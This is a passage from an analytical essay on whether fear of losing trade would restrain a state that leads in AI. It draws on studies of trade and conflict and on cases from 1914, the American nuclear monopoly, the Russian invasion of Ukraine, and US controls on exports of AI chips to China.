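That somewhat supports the view that trade losses grow with AI, but it has other explanations. The figures are in dollars, so higher prices account for part of the rise, as Axios notes. Companies are also building up a stock of equipment, and their purchases could drop once they have enough. And a country may buy more of something because it is cheap, even if it could do without it. Stronger evidence would be AI output stalling because a supplier cut deliveries, which has not happened on a large scale in the United States.

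The opposite view also lacks evidence so far. Davidson and Coey expect AI to speed up the search for substitutes, and this could well happen once AI does most research and robots do most construction. But AI didn't provide the solution in two recent supply shocks. Germany replaced Russian gas by importing gas through tankers and other pipelines and by using less in its factories, and the magnet shortage of 2025 ended because China issued export licences.

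A rupture would hurt the suppliers too, which gives them a reason not to start one. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the IMF raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because they sell AI hardware. A country that stopped selling to the United States would lose one of its two best customers. An AI leader might therefore expect its suppliers to tolerate a good deal before cutting it off, and to tolerate more the faster its orders grew.

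## Whether governments facing a large prize have counted trade losses

The prospect of losing trade restrains a government only if its leaders take that loss into account. Political scientists have tested whether they do by checking, across thousands of pairs of countries, whether those that trade more fight less. Historians have studied what leaders said and wrote when deciding whether to fight.

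### The statistical record

Solomon Polachek, an economist, published the first large statistical study of trade and conflict in 1980 and found less conflict between countries that depended on each other's trade. In the 1990s, John Oneal and Bruce Russett found the same for military disputes after allowing for democracy, alliances and distance. Katherine Barbieri, using data from 1870 to 1938, found more disputes between the countries with the closest trade ties. Thoenig writes in his survey of this research that most of the early studies agreed with Polachek, but that a few found no effect and others besides Barbieri also doubted his finding.

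Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured dependence. Oneal and Russett divided a country's trade with its partner by its GDP, while Barbieri divided it by the country's total trade. Suppose two neighbours each have foreign trade worth 4% of GDP and do half of it with each other, while another two have foreign trade worth 60% of GDP and do a tenth of it with each other. The first pair is five times as dependent as the second on Barbieri's measure (50% against 10%), but the second is three times as dependent as the first on Oneal and Russett's (6% against 2%). Oneal and Russett's measure is closer to T, the trade a state can expect to lose, because it compares trade with the partner to the whole economy.

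Neither measure can separate cause from effect. Neighbours trade more than distant countries do and have more to quarrel about, so trade and conflict can rise together without either causing the other. Governments also cut trade with countries they expect to fight, which can make trade seem to prevent more conflict than it does. Many early studies were open to both problems because they compared different pairs of countries instead of following the same pair over time. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett dealt with the second problem in 2010 by estimating the effect of conflict on trade alongside the effect of trade on conflict. They still found that trade between two countries reduces the risk of war, and Thoenig finds their method convincing.

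In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that each country's trade with everyone else makes it more likely. The effects were large for countries close to each other. The finding matters for an AI leader because a country with many other partners loses less by breaking with one of them. Martin and colleagues also predict from their theory that globalisation makes worldwide wars less likely and wars between two countries more likely.

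If they are right, a leader that sells AI to the whole world might lose little from a quarrel with one rival, as long as its other customers stay out of it. Breaking an agreement that all those customers had signed would put far more of its trade at risk.

Vincent Vicard, another economist, confirmed only the discouraging half of this result. He found that trading widely with other countries makes a dispute more likely to turn into a war, but that trade between the two opponents has no significant effect. He also found that customs unions and common markets cut the chance of escalation by about two-thirds, even after he allowed for how much their members traded. A likely reason is that their officials meet regularly and learn what the other side will accept. The meetings and inspections under an AI agreement might therefore do more for peace than the trade it put at stake.

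Because states have fought fewer than 150 wars with at least 1,000 military deaths since 1815, most of these researchers also count lesser clashes, down to displays of force. Wars make up only about one in seven disputes in the data Thoenig reports. Researchers also lack a measure of what each side hoped to win. The average effect of trade could therefore combine a strong effect in minor disputes with none in major ones, roughly as Gartzke, Li and Boehmer would expect.

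Long-run trends are also inconclusive. Conflict became less common as trade recovered after 1945, but it had also declined between the world wars, when trade was shrinking. The enormous growth of trade after 1990 brought no clear decline in conflict.

### 1914

The First World War is the usual counterexample to the theory that trade discourages war. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), Norman Angell argued that a conqueror could no longer profit from seizing a rich country, because much of its wealth consisted of credit and contracts that an invasion would destroy. He argued, for instance, that if a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks too.

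Angell thought governments might well fight because they wrongly believed that conquest paid, and he wrote the book to change their minds. Many people wrongly remember him as saying that war had become impossible. The war did not refute his actual argument, but it did show that a war can happen even when it is ruinous for trade.

There was plenty of trade to lose. John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) that before the First World War Germany had been Russia's best customer and Britain's second best, after India. Britain also bought more from Germany than from any country except the United States.

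Some leaders saw the danger. On 23 July 1914, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, warned the Austrian ambassador that a war among four great powers would interfere so much with trade that European credit and industry would collapse. David Lloyd George, who ran the British treasury at the time, later recalled that the governor of the Bank of England had begged him to keep Britain out of the war.

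Eleven days after his warning, Grey asked Parliament to support France and Belgium. He said Britain would suffer terribly whether it fought or not, because its foreign trade would stop when nobody on the continent was left to trade with. With its navy to protect its shipping, he said, Britain would "suffer but little more" by fighting than by standing aside.

Grey used the right baseline, the trade Britain would keep by staying neutral, and he thought that trade would be small. He may have been wrong, since the United States stayed neutral until 1917 and its exports boomed. He was also trying to win over a doubtful Parliament and had reason to play down the cost.

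Britain's prize was stopping Germany from dominating Europe. German leaders had a similar fear of Russia, which was building railways and enlarging its army. The foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, said the chief of the general staff told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe.

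The same general, Helmuth von Moltke, had considered the trade Germany would lose in a war. An earlier German plan for attacking France had sent troops through the Netherlands. Moltke dropped that part, largely because he wanted the Netherlands to stay neutral so that Germany could keep importing through it in a long war. He called the country Germany's "windpipe". The expected trade losses influenced his choice of route, but he was still willing to fight.

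Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue that 1914 is a poor test of the theory that trade discourages war, because the war began among countries that depended on each other much less than Britain and Germany did. Austria-Hungary, whose conflict with Serbia started the war, had once bought most of Serbia's exports, but it shut out Serbian pork in 1906 and Serbia found other markets. By 1914 the two had much less trade left to protect. Germany and Britain then joined a war that was already under way or about to begin. This argument helps explain where the war started, but it explains less well why the powers with the most to lose did not stop it.

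### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It could have tried to use them to stop the Soviet Union from getting any, and some prominent people thought it should at least threaten to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic weapons. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons.

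Trade had almost nothing to do with the American decision not to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviets bought only about 1% of American exports in 1947, and far less by 1949, after the American government began to require export licences. If fear of losing trade were the main restraint on a leading state, the United States should have been unusually free to attack.

The United States had other reasons for caution. It owned only nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not make the government surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States would also have lost its European markets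 in such an advance, but American planners worried mainly about the Soviet Union gaining control of European factories.

The monopoly was not much use for coercion short of war either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when it had no bomb, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal.

American officials also thought they had more time than they did. The Central Intelligence Agency expected the first Soviet bomb in about the middle of 1953, about four years after the Soviets actually tested one. A leader that overestimates how long its advantage will last sees less reason to use it at once, and an AI leader could make the same mistake.

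Public calls for a preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test, when the advantage was visibly running out. In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. A few days later, President Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of that year, gave practical as well as moral reasons against preventive war. It argued that an atomic attack alone would not force the Soviet Union to give in, and that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable.

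It is hard to know whether moral objections would have been enough to prevent an attack if the military had promised a quick and certain victory. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favorable moment. By then the country had many more bombs, but the Soviet Union could strike back. In the earlier formula, T was close to zero throughout, and the low chance of success, the other losses and the attitudes of leaders and voters restrained the United States.

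An AI leader that trusted its new weapons more than the Harmon committee trusted the atomic bomb would have fewer practical reasons to hold back. Whether it had any trade to lose would then matter much more.

### Russia and Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union accounted for more than a third of Russia's trade in goods. Western governments had warned for months that they would answer an invasion with severe sanctions. The prize was control over Ukraine's future, including whether it would ever join NATO, and Russian leaders apparently expected to win it within days or weeks.

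Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, applied their bargaining model to Russia and Ukraine. In the model, the chance of a settlement depends on what war would cost both sides together. Because the fighting took place in Ukraine, they put the economic damage at 31% of GDP for Ukraine and only 0.16% for Russia. Lost trade is therefore a much larger part of the cost to Russia than it was to either side in their study of the United States and China. An AI leader that attacked a weak country could likewise face little harm at home other than casualties and sanctions.

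After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. According to the model, this cut the losses Ukraine would suffer in a war by nearly two percentage points of consumption. It also raised the chance of war by more than five points, because the two countries together had less to lose from fighting.

Mayer and colleagues then asked what would have happened if other countries had credibly promised in 2021 to impose sanctions if there was an invasion. Without that promise, the chance that a dispute in 2021 ends in a settlement is 94% in their model. Promising the sanctions that Western governments imposed in 2022 raises it to 97.5%, and promising the wider package in force by 2024 raises it to nearly 100%. On these figures, a credible threat of the 2024 sanctions could have deterred the invasion.

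The threat works only if the sanctions depend on what Russia does. If Western governments had imposed the same sanctions in 2021 whether or not Russia invaded, the chance of a settlement would have fallen slightly, because Russia would already have lost much of its Western trade and would have had less left to lose by going to war. The researchers say the sanctions that followed the annexation of Crimea failed for the same reason, since they applied however Russia behaved afterwards.

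The results depend heavily on how the model was calibrated, though. Mayer and colleagues chose η, the amount of private information, so that a settlement was only just certain in 1995, soon after Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders. A 3% fall in the two countries' combined cost of war then lowers the chance of a settlement to 94%. If they had assumed that the combined cost in 1995 was 4% above the minimum needed for a certain settlement, the model would have shown no risk of war in 2021, so sanctions would have had no war to deter.

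They may also overstate how much trade the sanctions stopped. They treat their estimate as a 64% fall in sales of the targeted goods, but it is a coefficient of −0.636 from an equation in logarithms, which would normally mean a fall of 47%.

Even if their figures are right, the war had only a 6% chance of happening in the model. It may have been an unlikely event that happened anyway. But Russian leaders may also have wanted victory more than the model assumes, or expected to lose less in the war, and in that case the 2024 sanctions might not have stopped them.

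In a televised address on 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin said the West would always find a pretext for more sanctions and would impose them whatever happened in Ukraine. If he believed this, the threat of sanctions gave him little reason to hold back, as the model predicts for sanctions that come regardless. He may not have believed it, since a leader who has decided to invade has good reason to dismiss the harm from sanctions.

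Russian officials also seem to have underestimated the penalty. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the invasion. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said the next month that nobody forecasting Western sanctions could have imagined this. Western governments had threatened sanctions in 2021, but they had not described the ones they later imposed.

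### American controls on AI chips

The other episodes concern wars, or wars that might have happened. The United States has already given up trade to protect its AI lead without going to war.

For years the American government had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said it had to rethink this aim. For technologies such as advanced chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted by CSIS, a Washington think tank). Three weeks later, in October 2022, the government banned sales to China of the best AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them.

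Officials knew that American companies would lose sales. Fortune (2023) reported that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told an audience that included chip executives, "Such is life." She said that national security mattered more than short-term revenue, directly weighing lost trade against a technological lead.

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, had the most to lose. It responded to the controls by making a weaker chip for China, the H20, but in April 2025 the government began to require a licence for that as well. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it no longer needed. It expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, or about 15% of what it would otherwise have sold.

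$8 billion is about 0.1% of US GDP for one quarter. The true cost was lower, since some of the factory capacity and engineers could serve other customers. The government accepted this loss to protect its lead, but it might not accept one 50 times as large. The United States was also giving up export sales, which are easier to do without than imported chips or magnets.

Even so, the US government soon began to relax the controls. In July 2025 it said it would allow H20 sales again, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. In January 2026 the government began to consider H200 licences case by case, with a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved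 AI chips to China* (2026).

Commercial pressure clearly contributed to the January decision, which followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. The government's share of the revenue gave it another reason to want the sales.

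The government also had other motives for loosening the controls. Huang and some officials argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, a strategic argument as well as a commercial one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary in 2025, linked the return of the H20 to the agreement under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. If he was right, the loss of a cheap but essential import did at least as much to loosen the controls as billions of dollars in lost sales.

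China then did more than the United States to limit the trade. American officials approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under Chinese government licences. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports.

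Chinese companies needed these chips, but their government was limiting its own AI industry's supply so that the country would depend less on a seller that had cut it off before. Copeland's theory predicts that a state will behave this way when it expects its trade to end. This behaviour also means that the American controls are reducing American leverage, because another ban would hurt China less if it were buying fewer chips.

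On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It gave no reason. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

By then Nvidia could easily afford to stop. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the previous quarter, about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. The H20 had brought in about 10% of revenue in the quarter when the government restricted it, even though sales stopped early. The AI boom had created so many other buyers that the Chinese market mattered much less to the company, at least while the boom lasted.

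The American government was tightening other controls at the same time. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the Commerce Department, announced a rule that month to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip ban by renting computing power abroad. Data centres that rent them a significant amount of it now need a licence for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Malaysia and Thailand sell AI hardware to the United States, so the government was willing to annoy two of its suppliers to protect its lead, though it probably did not expect either of them to stop selling.

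### How far these cases apply to an AI lead

No government in these cases had an advantage as large as the one Davidson imagines. The United States came closest after 1945, when it had the only nuclear weapons and, by common estimates, about half of the world's manufacturing. Davidson thinks a country needs about half of world output to outgrow everyone else. But the American share was about to shrink as Europe and Japan recovered, partly with American aid, whereas the share of the leading country he imagines would grow every year. The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a state can hold a great advantage for four years without attacking its main rival, but weak evidence of how a state would act if it expected an easy and permanent victory.

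It seems safer to reason from smaller prizes to larger ones. The European powers risked a great deal of trade in 1914, though the most any of them could hope to win was far less than permanent dominance of the world. A government willing to take that risk would hardly become more careful because the prize was bigger, but it might if the trade were harder to replace. Moltke could plan to import food and raw materials through the Netherlands, but an AI leader that had broken with the Dutch could not get ASML's chipmaking machines through a neutral port.

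Fear also drove these decisions more than greed did. Germany feared Russia, Britain feared Germany, and the advocates of preventive war feared a Soviet bomb. The American chip controls are partly defensive too. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about a secure leader that is tempted to take more. Drexler expects such a leader to be fairly easy to restrain.

Looking mainly at wars also makes trade seem a weaker restraint than it is, because historians may not notice when a government drops a demand for fear of losing trade. The Agadir crisis of 1911 is remembered partly because the financial panic in Germany was so visible. A minister who decided against a threat because it would upset an important supplier might leave no record.

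The statements by Grey and Putin are useful even though both men had obvious motives for making them. Each said that his country would lose trade anyway, not that trade was unimportant. Grey's reason was that the rest of Europe would be at war, and Putin's was that the West was determined to punish Russia. An AI leader could easily come to believe that it would lose trade anyway if its rivals were already cutting their purchases, as China has been doing with American chips.
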